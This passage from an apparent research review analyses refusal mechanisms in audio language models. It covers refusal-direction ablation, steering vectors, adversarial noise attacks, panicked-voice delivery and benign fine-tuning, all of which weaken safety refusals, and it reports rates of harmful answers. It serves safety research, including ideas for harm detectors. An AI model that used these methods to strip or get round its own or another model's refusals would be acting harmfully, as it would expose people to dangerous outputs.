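These results make it unlikely that speech bypasses the text refusal mechanism in Qwen2.5-Omni, at least when the speech is clean, but they don't show that speech engages it as strongly as text does. Each transfer figure is a fraction of the effect within one kind of input, so the 99% would be the same whether typed requests started with a margin of 7 or 14. In Yang and colleagues' test, this model refused spoken requests, if anything, slightly more reliably than typed ones.

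All of Foo and Lee's recordings were clean readings by a synthetic voice. The contrast between layer 16 and the projector held for three other synthetic voices. But they didn't test human recordings or vary emotion, speed or background noise, so their results don't show whether the connection weakens when a speaker panics. Qian and Li did measure projections for emotional speech, but in Qwen2-Audio, which Foo and Lee didn't test.

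### Two warnings about the refusal margin

Harmful speech was almost perfectly distinguishable from harmless speech at layer 8, but removing the direction there did little. Foo and Lee therefore warn against inferring where refusal happens from where harm is easy to detect. Later layers may have compensated for the removal. Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, but layer 15 has a large effect on its own, so this result doesn't establish whether later layers compensated.

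The templates probably made detection easier. The harmful requests were natural commands, while the harmless ones followed fixed patterns, so a direction could partly capture the difference in phrasing. When Foo and Lee recomputed the layer 16 direction with natural harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection of safe requests that sound dangerous, the margin fell by 1.79 instead of 7.10. From a starting margin of 6.85, that smaller fall would leave a refusal opener about 160 times as likely as a compliant one.

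Even that smaller effect may not be specific to harm. Foo and Lee also removed directions computed from two sets of harmless prompts, which changed the margin by 0.47 on average but by as much as 1.89 in one case. They therefore describe their direction as linked to refusal rather than as a pure measure of harmfulness. The evidence for a difference between layers is stronger, because the direction computed with natural prompts changed the margin by only 0.03 at layer 8.

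They also warn that lowering the margin doesn't always produce a harmful answer. The table covers the four models they tested on held-out kinds of harm. The last column gives the share of refusals that became harmful answers after they removed the direction.

| Model | Original margin | Change in margin | Refusals turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
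| Voxtral Mini | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher margins, so a similar fall may have left them still inclined to refuse. Voxtral Mini fits this explanation less well. Its margin should have fallen the furthest below zero, but it still refused about half of the requests it had refused before. The comparison is rough because the original margins and the changes come from separate runs.

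The first token also does not always predict the rest of an answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched a judge's verdict on 81% of 180 answers. They agreed on 97% of answers with margins beyond 3 in either direction, but on 70% of answers produced after ablation, whose margins were mostly near zero. If a change in delivery brings a model close to the threshold, the margin will be least reliable in the cases of interest.

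DeSTA2.5 is unusual because its backbone receives a speech recogniser's transcript as well as the audio. Its refusals could depend on the transcript alone, as in older voice assistants. This may be why altering the sound barely weakened them in Feng and colleagues' test.

### Steering with speech

Lin and colleagues wanted to make audio models safer without retraining them. They converted FigStep, a collection of harmful questions, to speech and had a language model write a harmless counterpart to each question. The model paired "How can I make a fake bank statement?" with a question about obtaining an official one. Each recording came with a written instruction to give detailed steps. They used 100 pairs to compute steering vectors and the other 250 to test them.

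Two of the vectors came from speech. With $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ for the average activation of a group of recordings at a given layer, these were

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{h2s}}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}},\qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{c2r}}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{answered}}$$

Lin and colleagues computed a harmful-to-safe vector and a compliance-to-refusal vector. They got the second by comparing harmful questions that the model refused with ones it answered. They also computed a vector from a written refusal by adding the sentence "I cannot assist with that." beside each harmful recording and subtracting the average activation without that sentence. To limit wrongful refusals, they then removed the parts of this vector that overlapped most with ordinary variation among harmless questions.

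They added one tenth of the chosen vector to the model's activations while it generated its answer. The table gives the percentage of harmful spoken questions that got a harmful answer.

| Vector added | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Voxtral Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 15.6 | 42.0 | 7.2 | 34.0 |
| Harmful-to-safe | 84.0 | 72.4 | 58.8 | 62.8 | 50.8 |
| Compliance-to-refusal | 90.8 | 30.7 | 52.3 | 15.2 | 26.8 |
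| Written refusal | 10.8 | 10.0 | 31.2 | 5.2 | 30.0 |

The harmful-to-safe vector raised the rate in all five models, and the compliance-to-refusal vector raised it in four. The written-refusal vector lowered it in all five, though only slightly in Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral Mini. When Lin and colleagues computed a vector by pairing the written refusal with harmless recordings, it also lowered the rate, to 27.6% in Qwen2-Audio and 6.8% in Kimi-Audio. This suggests that the vector captures something about refusing that doesn't depend on a harmful question.

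Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to how speech activations are arranged. In a t-SNE map of Qwen2-Audio, typed harmful and harmless questions overlapped in the early layers and separated in the middle ones, while spoken questions were separate from the start. The researchers argue that this leaves no shared region through which a vector could move a request, so vectors computed from speech act like noise.

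### The harmful-to-safe vector points away from refusal

The harmful-to-safe vector is the standard refusal direction with its sign reversed, because Lin and colleagues subtracted the harmful average from the harmless one. In the two-dimensional example, their vector would be $(-4,-3)$. Adding the full vector to the calm stop-sign question would move the activation from (4.5, 4) to (0.5, 1) and the projection from 6.0 to 1.0, so the model would answer.

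More harmful answers are therefore what this vector should produce if speech is well connected to refusal. The newer models show this most clearly. For them, Lin and colleagues report how often each model refused harmless questions and a balanced score:

$$\text{BRR}=\frac{1+\text{RR}_{\text{harmful}}-\text{RR}_{\text{harmless}}}{2}$$

Here RR is the share of questions that got a recognisable refusal, so the two reported figures determine the refusal rate for harmful questions. The harmful-to-safe vector cut that rate from 43.6% to 1.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 91.6% to 31.2% in Qwen3-Omni. Random noise would be unlikely to remove nearly all of a model's refusals while leaving its other abilities intact. Lin and colleagues checked those abilities in Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, where general scores on audio tasks changed by at most about 0.1 points on a 10-point scale.

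The two studies agree on this point, even for the same model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the refusal margin rose when Foo and Lee added the harmful-minus-harmless speech direction, and refusals almost disappeared when Lin and colleagues added the reverse. Foo and Lee's result also weakens the explanation based on early separation. In their test, harmful and harmless speech were already easy to tell apart at layer 8, yet a speech direction still controlled the margin at layer 16.

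In Lin and colleagues' main results, the harmful-to-safe vector lowered the rate of harmful answers in only one case, with Qwen2-Audio on a benchmark of altered recordings. It also lowered the rate in the base version of Qwen2-Audio, which hasn't had instruction training. But that version refused harmful and harmless questions at nearly the same rate, so it is a poor test of a refusal direction.

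### The compliance-to-refusal vector is harder to explain

The compliance-to-refusal vector points from answered questions to refused ones, so a wrong sign can't explain why it failed. Adding it should have increased refusals, but the refusal rate for harmful questions fell from 43.6% to 8.4% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 91.6% to 48.8% in Qwen3-Omni. It also fell in Voxtral Mini, from 43.2% to 36.0%, so more refusals can't explain why harmful answers became less common in that model.

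The vector may have captured something other than refusal, because the refused and answered groups contained different questions, unlike the matched pairs used to compute the harmful-to-safe vector. If a model refused most questions about weapons and answered most about fraud, the vector would partly encode the difference in subject. One group could also be small. If Kimi-Audio answered the 100 questions used to compute the vectors at the same rate as the test questions, its answered group would have contained only about 16 recordings.

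The way Lin and colleagues applied the vectors is a less likely cause, because they applied the written-refusal vector in the same way and it worked. They changed activations during the answer, whereas Foo and Lee changed one layer at a time and included every position in the prompt.

A similar vector does work on typed requests. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the average activation for harmful prompts that a model refused and subtracted the average for those it answered. Adding the resulting vector made the model refuse nearly all the harmful prompts it had answered. The contrast with speech is the best evidence in Lin and colleagues' results that refusal is more weakly connected to speech than to text, although the two studies used different models, prompts and steering strengths.

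Their numerical evidence for a difference between speech and text is harder to interpret. The CKA similarity between harmful and harmless questions was 0.06 in speech and 0.67 in text. But CKA ignores each group's average, so it can't measure the difference between averages that makes up the harmful-to-safe vector. A low score means the harmful questions are arranged differently from their harmless partners. The average difference might then describe few individual pairs well. That could make a steering vector less precise, but wouldn't stop it from working.

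Lin and colleagues also didn't test the same harmful-to-safe vector on typed questions as a control. It should have reduced refusals there too. They didn't reverse the vector's sign and test it on speech either. If the reversed vector (harmful minus harmless speech) increased refusals in Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, their conclusion that speech activations can't steer refusal would be wrong.

The models may still differ. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) compared models' activations for spoken and written versions of the same questions, and found that the two were only weakly aligned in Qwen2-Audio. In other models, closer alignment didn't guarantee the same answers to both versions. The strong transfer that Foo and Lee found in Qwen2.5-Omni may therefore not hold for Qwen2-Audio, the model with the most disputed results on delivery.

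Lin and colleagues' own test of delivery was small. They gave Qwen2-Audio 50 AdvBench recordings each of an imitated celebrity accent, louder emphasis, laughter and unedited speech. Without steering, the model gave 0, 0, 2 and 1 harmful answers respectively. These requests are so blunt that the model would probably refuse them even if a changed voice weakened the connection between speech and refusal.

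### Restoring refusals by patching

Activation patching provides some evidence about where a model's refusal of spoken requests can be restored after an attack. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) tried to make models comply by using noise computed from the models' weights. The attacks succeeded on 79% of requests to Qwen2-Audio. The researchers then measured how much the noise changed each neuron's activation, on average, across every position in the input.

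Patching the most affected neurons, by replacing their values with those from the clean recording, stopped most attacks in both the speech encoder and the backbone, but patching the backbone gave better results. Patching 5% of the backbone's neurons kept the quality of ordinary answers at 6.8 out of 10, the same as with no defence. The best encoder patches scored 6.3 to 6.4.

The better results in the backbone don't show that the fault began there. The clean values came from a run without the attack, so copying them could transfer the refusal regardless of where the noise first caused the fault. Djanibekov and colleagues also counted irrelevant and meaningless replies as successful defences, and they didn't measure the refusal direction.

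Random noise caused no failures in Djanibekov and colleagues' test, so we can learn little from the attacks about ordinary background noise. They report no successful attacks on LLaMA-Omni with clean speech, but in Peng and colleagues' test the model gave harmful answers to most spoken requests. Djanibekov and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the model produced a target response, so they may have missed harmful answers that took another form.

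### Does non-text input weaken the refusal signal?

The clearest evidence for a weaker connection to speech comes from work on multimodal models in general. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) measured how well a text-aligned refusal direction separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. Non-text inputs reduced the separation. The more these inputs shifted a model's activations, the weaker the separation became and the more often attacks succeeded.

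It also tested whether the shift was the cause. Counteracting the estimated shift restored the separation between harmful and harmless activations and made the models safer. If the correction is the same vector for every input, it moves both kinds of activation equally, so it can't change the gap between them at the layer where it is applied. The gap must then widen in later layers, once they receive activations more like those for text. Consistent with this, the corrected models recovered their ability to recognise and refuse harmful inputs during later processing.

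The refusal signal may also fade partway through the network. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of vision-language models, describes evidence that the refusal vector's magnitude collapses in the middle layers when different types of input conflict. These are the layers where Foo and Lee found that refusal depends most on a single direction. But a conflict between inputs, such as an image and a written question, is different from a request made entirely in speech, and Foo and Lee's results don't suggest a collapse in Qwen2.5-Omni with clean speech.

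Research on images shows that the refusal signal can be weaker even when activations don't project less onto the text refusal direction. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that image activations point strongly along this direction even when the content is safe. In Gemma 3, the direction barely separated safe inputs from unsafe ones. Subtracting the component common to images made the text direction more useful. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the shift caused by adding an image overlapped with the text refusal direction in all 15 settings it tested.

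This pattern resembles the narrowed gap in this section's opening example, but here every input also moves towards refusal. It isn't clear whether speech has the same effect. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes earlier work that found speech and text representations had similar directions but different magnitudes. A smaller magnitude would reduce the projection onto the refusal direction, but many models rescale activations before each layer, which could undo much of the difference.

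A stronger connection between refusal and speech wouldn't prevent every failure. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) found that attacks designed for text also work when converted to speech, and argues that close alignment between speech and text transfers a text model's weaknesses along with its abilities. Better alignment should make the model respond more similarly to spoken and written requests, but this improves refusals only where the model reliably refuses the written version.

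### A comparison with other languages

Translating a request, like speaking it, changes its form but keeps its meaning, and researchers have studied refusals across languages in more detail than refusals of spoken requests. Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and computed refusal directions in text models. Removing the English direction increased harmful answers in every language. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, and the models then answered roughly 90% or more of harmful prompts in most languages.

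The directions were nearly parallel, yet refusals were far from equally reliable. Wang and colleagues explain this by weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measured it with the silhouette score, which for each prompt is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to prompts in the same group and $b$ the average distance to prompts in the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1.

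| Language | Harmful prompts answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

English has the best separation and the fewest harmful answers, but this relationship doesn't hold across the other languages. German has slightly worse separation than Chinese but far fewer harmful answers, while Yoruba has the second-highest separation score and by far the most harmful answers. Wang and colleagues note that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group lies close to the harmless one. Where the prompts lie relative to the refusal threshold probably matters more than the overall separation.

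Steering was also less effective for Yoruba. Adding the English refusal direction reduced harmful answers to zero for most languages in Gemma 2, but only from 58% to 28% for Yoruba. So a model may not use a shared refusal direction effectively for every form of input.

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that refusal directions transferred between English and Chinese within diffusion models, which generate many tokens in parallel, but had no effect when moved to a conventional language model. The transfer from text to speech in Qwen2.5-Omni is more like the transfer between languages, since text and speech pass through the same backbone.

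The most careful internal measurements for speech come from models that already refuse spoken requests well. Foo and Lee excluded LLaMA-Omni because they needed refusals to analyze. They also didn't test SALMONN, whose smaller version lost most of its refusals when requests moved from text to neutral speech. A weak connection between speech and refusal is most plausible in these two models, and strong transfer in Qwen2.5-Omni is weak evidence about either of them.

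## Does the model still recognise the harm when it fails to refuse?

A model may answer a harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm, or it may recognise the harm and still not refuse. Researchers have found signs of both failures in text models. In audio language models, a panicked voice can weaken the refusal signal, but nobody seems to have measured whether the model's recognition of harm weakens too. If a model still recognises the harm, developers could use that signal to catch requests it fails to refuse.

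### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared text chat models' activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. When the researchers removed those markers, the models refused harmful instructions much less often, which suggests that refusals sometimes form at the markers.

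When a model accepted a harmful instruction, its activations at the end of the instruction were closer to those for harmful instructions it refused than to those for harmless instructions it accepted. At the end of the prompt, the reverse was true. Activations at the end of the instruction therefore seem to reflect whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt seem to reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

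Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one at the first place gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so the researchers couldn't show from refusals alone that the two do different things. They therefore asked the models whether an instruction could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For an instruction to make a cake, the normal answer was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction didn't change it.

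The second of these results is weaker than it looks. "No" is the right answer about a cake, but it can also begin a refusal, so the refusal direction may simply have made that word more likely. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers accept that this is possible. The result for the harmfulness direction doesn't have this problem, because a model inclined to refuse would be unlikely to say "Certainly".

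Some jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal in these models while the harm signal stayed strong. But a later paper, *HARC* (2026), reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the model starts its answer.

With both signals measured, the two failures would look different:

| Response to a harmful request | Harm signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal at the end of the prompt |
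|---|---|---|
| Model recognises the harm and refuses | strong | strong |
| Model doesn't recognise the harm | weak | weak |
| Model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse | strong | weak |

The refusal signal alone isn't enough to tell whether the model missed the harm or recognised it but didn't go on to refuse. In the earlier stop-sign example, the panicked question's low projection would be consistent with either failure.

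Measurements on speech have mostly covered only the last token position. Foo and Lee, for example, computed their refusal-linked direction at the last token of the prompt. Measuring the harm signal may also be harder in speech, because a recording ends with audio vectors that may represent little more than silence, whereas a written instruction ends with a word. Researchers would first have to find where in the sequence a model registers harm.

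### What happens when the language changes

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, looked for both kinds of failure in three text models across languages. They took 385 harmful requests, wrote a harmless partner for each, and put both into 18 languages. They then sorted the failures into three types:

- In an upstream failure, the harm signal is too weak to trigger a refusal.
- In a downstream failure, the model represents the harm but something suppresses the refusal.
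- In a mixed failure, both signals are weak.

Most failures were mixed, and none were downstream. A few were upstream, all in the languages with the least training data, such as Yoruba and Zulu.

A change of delivery is probably most like a switch to the group of languages that includes Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi. In these languages, probes inside the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even where the models often failed to refuse. The probes scored at least 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ifebi and colleagues attribute the failures to the direction of the harm signal. The main harm direction lay 40 to 65 degrees from the English one in the languages with the most data, and was nearly perpendicular to it in those with the least. A refusal mechanism tuned to the English signal would then receive little input, even though a probe could still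 find the harm.

An unfamiliar voice could have the same effect, leading the model to represent the harm in a form that its refusal mechanism doesn't respond to. This would blur the distinction between the two failures, because the model could "recognise" the harm when judged by a probe but not when judged by its refusal mechanism.

The comparison calls for caution for two reasons. Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language, and each probe may only be detecting the words that distinguish harmful requests from their partners. The relation between the signals also varied by model. Across languages, a stronger harm signal went with a weaker refusal signal in Llama 3.1 and Aya (correlations of −0.68 and −0.79), but with a stronger one in Qwen2.5 (+0.53). Qwen2.5-Omni is built on Qwen2.5, so the Llama 3.1 and Aya results may be a poor guide to it.

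### What a panicked voice changes in Qwen2-Audio

Qian and Li measured most directly how delivery affects a model's internal activations. In Qwen2-Audio, the projection on the refusal direction fell from +0.42 for neutral speech to −0.31 for panicked speech, with fast speech and a commanding voice in between. The cosine similarity between activations at layer 14 and a "refusal centroid", an average that represents refusal, was 0.92 for neutral speech and 0.65 for emotional speech.

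Both results fit the large rise in harmful answers that Qian and Li observed with the same kinds of delivery. However, they took the internal measurements on a separate set of examples, so the results don't show whether the requests with the lowest projections were the ones that got harmful answers. The results also don't show whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and still didn't refuse. A refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so a lower projection onto it could mean a weaker harm signal, a weaker refusal signal or both.

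Their patching test tried to find where the change happens. They examined attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the input. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, they computed

$$I_{\ell,h}=\text{AUC}_{\ell,h}\times|\Delta\text{Ref}_{\ell,h}|$$

The first factor measures how well a probe on that head separates "harmful" from "refusal-aligned" activations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The second is the average change in similarity to the refusal centroid between neutral and panicked speech. Head 11 in layer 14 had the highest score, $0.81\times0.27\approx0.22$.

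Qian and Li ranked the heads on 60% of the examples and tested the top-ranked head on the rest. Replacing its activations with "benign" ones made harmful answers less frequent. A half-and-half blend had an intermediate effect, and random replacements had almost none. This ordering fits the idea that the head contributes to refusal, but Qian and Li describe the results only in words, so the effect could be large or small. They also don't make clear whether the "benign" activations came from neutral recordings of the same requests or from harmless requests.

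Even a large effect wouldn't show whether the model still recognised the harm. If the activations came from a neutral recording, copying them could restore the harm signal, which would then trigger a refusal, or it could restore the refusal signal directly. The probe's labels make these explanations harder to separate because they contrast harm with refusal, even though a harmful request that the model refuses belongs in both groups.

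Qian and Li themselves list competing explanations for their internal results: an unfamiliar kind of input, a change in how attention moves information, and behaviour resembling empathy.

Their description of the model also seems to contain an error. They count 28 layers of 28 heads, or 784 heads in total, but Cheng and colleagues plotted activations from layer 31 of Qwen2-Audio. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, lists 32 layers of 32 heads for the model's predecessor, Qwen-Audio-Chat, with each head handling 128 of the 4,096 numbers in an activation. Qwen2-Audio's activations are also 4,096 numbers long, and 4,096 doesn't divide evenly by 28.

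Qian and Li may have mistakenly given the layer count of a newer model, Qwen2.5-Omni, which does have 28 layers. If they searched only 784 heads and the model has 1,024, they left out almost a quarter, and one of the omitted heads might have ranked higher. The error matters less for the projections, which don't depend on the number of heads, but it is another reason to replicate the study.

### Fine-tuning on harmless speech

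The strongest claim that an audio model can recognise harm and still not refuse comes from *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, which tested the effect of further training on ordinary, harmless speech. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, keeping the speech encoders frozen and adapting only the backbones.

The researchers' main training set had about 6,000 factual questions, recorded by speakers from 11 English-speaking regions. They compared random samples of these questions with samples chosen for their similarity to harmful requests. They then tested the models on 520 AdvBench requests in synthetic speech.

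In the worst case, training Kimi-Audio on the quarter of the questions whose transcripts were closest in meaning to harmful requests raised its rate of harmful answers from 4.6% to 87.1%. Training on a random quarter raised it only to 5.4%. On the same training set, the rate rose from 7.7% to as much as 32.1% for Audio Flamingo 3, and from 0.2% to as much as 37.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate stayed below 2% on three other training sets, so the effect depends heavily on the training data.

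The questions that caused the damage don't look suspicious. When the researchers measured similarity with a speech encoder, one of the questions closest to a request for hacking instructions was about when the polio vaccine was developed.

The most damaging kind of similarity differed between models. The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful after training on the closest quarter of the questions. The researchers measured similarity of meaning from transcripts, similarity of sound with WavLM, and a mixture of the two with Whisper.

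| Model | Path from encoder to backbone | Before | Meaning | Sound | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | Two encoders, one producing discrete tokens | 4.6 | 87.1 | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Two-layer network that compresses the output | 7.7 | 20.2 | 2.9 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Encoder output passed on unmodified | 0.2 | 9.4 | 23.5 | 30.1 |

The study attributes this to the design of the projector. Kimi-Audio's discrete tokens keep the content of speech but lose detail about the speaker, so meaning matters most. Audio Flamingo 3's projector discards much of the acoustic detail, which would explain why training on similar-sounding questions did no damage. Qwen2.5-Omni passes that detail on, so similarity of sound matters more.

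This is plausible, but the pattern disappears in larger samples. After training on the closest three-quarters of the questions, Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers slightly more often when closeness was measured by sound (19.2%) than by meaning (16.9%). Choosing questions by meaning did the most damage to Audio Flamingo 3 (32.1%), while meaning and sound gave almost equal rates for Qwen2.5-Omni. Any two samples of that size share at least two-thirds of their questions, so how they are chosen should matter less, but Audio Flamingo 3's rates still ranged from 3.7% to 32.1%. Results from random samples also varied widely. Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers 2.9% of the time after training on a random half of the data and 32.7% after training on a random three-quarters. These differences may depend partly on chance in the training runs.

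The earlier café noise result also complicates the account of Kimi-Audio. When the researchers added the noise to the same questions that had produced the 87.1% rate, the rate fell to 1.0%. The sound of the training data evidently matters a great deal, even in the model where meaning was supposed to dominate.

### Do the fine-tuned models still recognise harm?

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* concludes that the fine-tuned models still detect harmful content but have stopped refusing it. Its internal measurements cover only refusal, and only in two models. The researchers computed a refusal direction from each original model and projected the fine-tuned model's activations onto it. In the original models, the projection rose sharply between layers 20 and 26. The table shows approximate values at layer 26. All the fine-tuned versions in it were trained on questions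 chosen for similarity of meaning.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Projection | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | None | 186 | 7.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Closest quarter, as speech | 34 | 20.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Closest three-quarters, as speech | 8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 310 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Closest quarter, as speech | 37 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Closest quarter, as text | 42 | 16.4 |

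For Audio Flamingo 3, a lower projection goes with more harmful answers. When the researchers trained it on transcripts of the same closest quarter, its refusal signal stayed near the original level and harmful answers fell to 2.1%. Qwen2.5-Omni fits this pattern less well. The researchers say that text training suppressed its refusal signal more deeply than speech training did, but at layer 26 the projection was slightly higher after text training, even though text training led to more harmful answers.

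The direction for Qwen2.5-Omni is also unreliable. To compute each direction, the researchers took the average activation for AdvBench requests that the original model refused and subtracted the average for those it answered. Audio Flamingo 3 refused 480 and answered 40. Qwen2.5-Omni refused 519 and answered one. The activation for a single request reflects its subject, wording and length as well as the model's willingness to answer it. If requests in each group vary around their average with variance $\sigma^2$ along some axis, then the difference between averages of $n_R$ refused and $n_C$ answered requests has variance

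$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_R}+\frac{1}{n_C}\right)$$

This is about $0.027\sigma^2$ for Audio Flamingo 3 and $1.002\sigma^2$ for Qwen2.5-Omni, so Qwen2.5-Omni's typical error is about six times as large. Its 519 refusals don't help, because nearly all of the error comes from the one answered request.

The researchers acknowledge that the group is small but say the direction still clearly separates the fine-tuned versions. This is weak support, because fine-tuning shifts activations along many directions, and a direction that mostly reflected the topic of a single request might also separate the versions. Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, as Foo and Lee did, would avoid this problem. The study didn't analyse activations in Kimi-Audio, so it provides no evidence of what happened inside the model to produce the 87.1% result.

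The study's first argument that recognition survives is that the encoder was frozen during fine-tuning, so the backbone receives the same information about each recording as before. This shows that the words are still available, but recognising a request as harmful depends on how the backbone processes them, and fine-tuning changed the backbone. It could receive identical vectors and still separate harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly than before.

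The models also kept most of their general ability. On a set of spoken reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by 5.3 points in Kimi-Audio and 4.0 in Audio Flamingo 3, and rose by 0.7 in Qwen2.5-Omni. The models could evidently still understand questions, so general incoherence doesn't explain the lost refusals. But the tasks covered subjects such as navigation and sport, so the results are weak evidence about whether the models could still recognise harm.

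The best evidence that the fine-tuned models still recognise harm comes from a test with a safety system prompt, a written instruction placed before the conversation. It told the models to refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests. The rate of harmful answers to AdvBench requests fell from 65.6% to zero in Kimi-Audio (a different version from the one that reached 87.1%), from 24.4% to zero in Audio Flamingo 3, and from 30.1% to 0.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni. A model can follow such an instruction selectively only if it can identify which requests are harmful.

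However, the published results for the prompt cover only harmful requests, so they can't rule out that the prompt made the models more likely to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Even if the models refused mainly harmful requests, that would show only that they can recognise harm when told to look for it. Without the instruction, the harm signal might be much weaker.

Work on text models makes the study's conclusion more plausible. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal harm signal. If so, recognition could well survive milder fine-tuning on harmless speech. But the same finding undermines the study's claim that fine-tuning text models, by contrast, overwrites both detection and refusal.

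### From fine-tuning to a change of voice

A panicked voice changes what the encoder sends to the backbone, whereas fine-tuning changes the backbone itself and leaves the encoder's output for a given recording the same. The fine-tuning results show that refusals can weaken while general ability remains, but not that a different voice causes the same kind of failure. A change of voice might even put recognition at greater risk, because it changes the input the backbone uses to recognise the harm.

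The closest evidence from unmodified models is also about refusal. In *Acoustic Interference*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that audio with harmless content can lower refusal-related activation in a model's later layers.

A change of voice might defeat more of a model's refusals if fine-tuning has already lowered its refusal signal, because more requests should then be near the threshold. The fine-tuning study tested its models only with plain synthetic speech, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

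Researchers could test whether a model recognises harm even if they can't access its activations. They would take requests that the model refuses in a calm voice but answers in a panicked one, play both recordings, and ask in writing whether each request could cause harm. If the answer was yes for both, the model could still recognise the harm in the panicked recording. A "no" for the panicked one alone would suggest that the voice had interfered with recognition. They would need to include harmless requests in both voices, in case the model answers yes to anything that sounds panicked. The question might also lead the model to detect harm it would otherwise have missed, so a yes would be weaker evidence than a no.

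An internal test would avoid that problem. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads a text model's harm signal directly. In Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. A similar detector trained on calm speech could be run on panicked recordings that the model answers. If it still flagged them, the harm signal would have survived the change of voice, and developers could use the detector to block the answers. If it missed them, the signal might have disappeared or only moved to a different direction. A second detector trained on panicked speech could help tell which.

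## Do models treat tone of voice as part of the request?

An audio language model may answer a harmful request spoken in a panicked voice because it takes panic as a sign that the speaker urgently needs help. On this view, the model recognises what the tone conveys but gives it too much weight against the harm in the words. This would be a case of competing objectives rather than mismatched generalisation, in which unfamiliar sound confuses the model. Some recent voice systems do act on alarm in a voice, but what a voice conveys mostly doesn't predict when refusals fail.

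### How a model could learn to give in to distress

Some developers train voice models to respond to tone. *OSUM-EChat* (2025) describes a spoken chatbot that learns to recognise cues in the voice, then to use them together with the speaker's words when it replies. *ParaS2S* (2025) assumes that emotion and tone help shape what a speaker means. According to *Reflecting Twice before Speaking with Empathy* (2026), its researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-Omni to score replies, then used the scores to train Kimi-Audio to match its replies to the speaker's delivery.

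Such training could unintentionally weaken refusals. If every distressed speaker in the training data has a harmless request and gets a warm, useful answer, the model may learn to help distressed speakers in general. A flat refusal to someone who is sobbing might also score badly.

There is little sign that this happened to the models in the refusal tests. Qwen2-Audio dates from 2024, before either project. *Sympatheia* (2026), which describes an emotionally adaptive voice assistant, lists Qwen3-Omni and Kimi-Audio among models that preserve vocal cues but for which empathetic replies are not a primary objective. A model could still learn the association from ordinary text, where people in an emergency usually get help.

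### Predictions that separate tone from drift

| Test | If tone is part of the request | If unfamiliar sound causes drift |
|---|---|---|
| Different emotions | Fear and urgency weaken refusal most | Any emotion can, depending on where it shifts the activations |
| The same emotion put into words | Similar effect | No particular relation |
| Different kinds of request | Largest effect where distress suggests an emergency | Largest effect on requests already close to the threshold |
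| Sounds that convey nothing | No effect | Can weaken refusal |

Almost any result could seem to fit the predictions for tone after the fact, because fast speech could suggest hurry and a whisper could suggest danger. The predictions are most useful for emotions and sounds that give a model no obvious reason to help.

### Do the models notice the tone?

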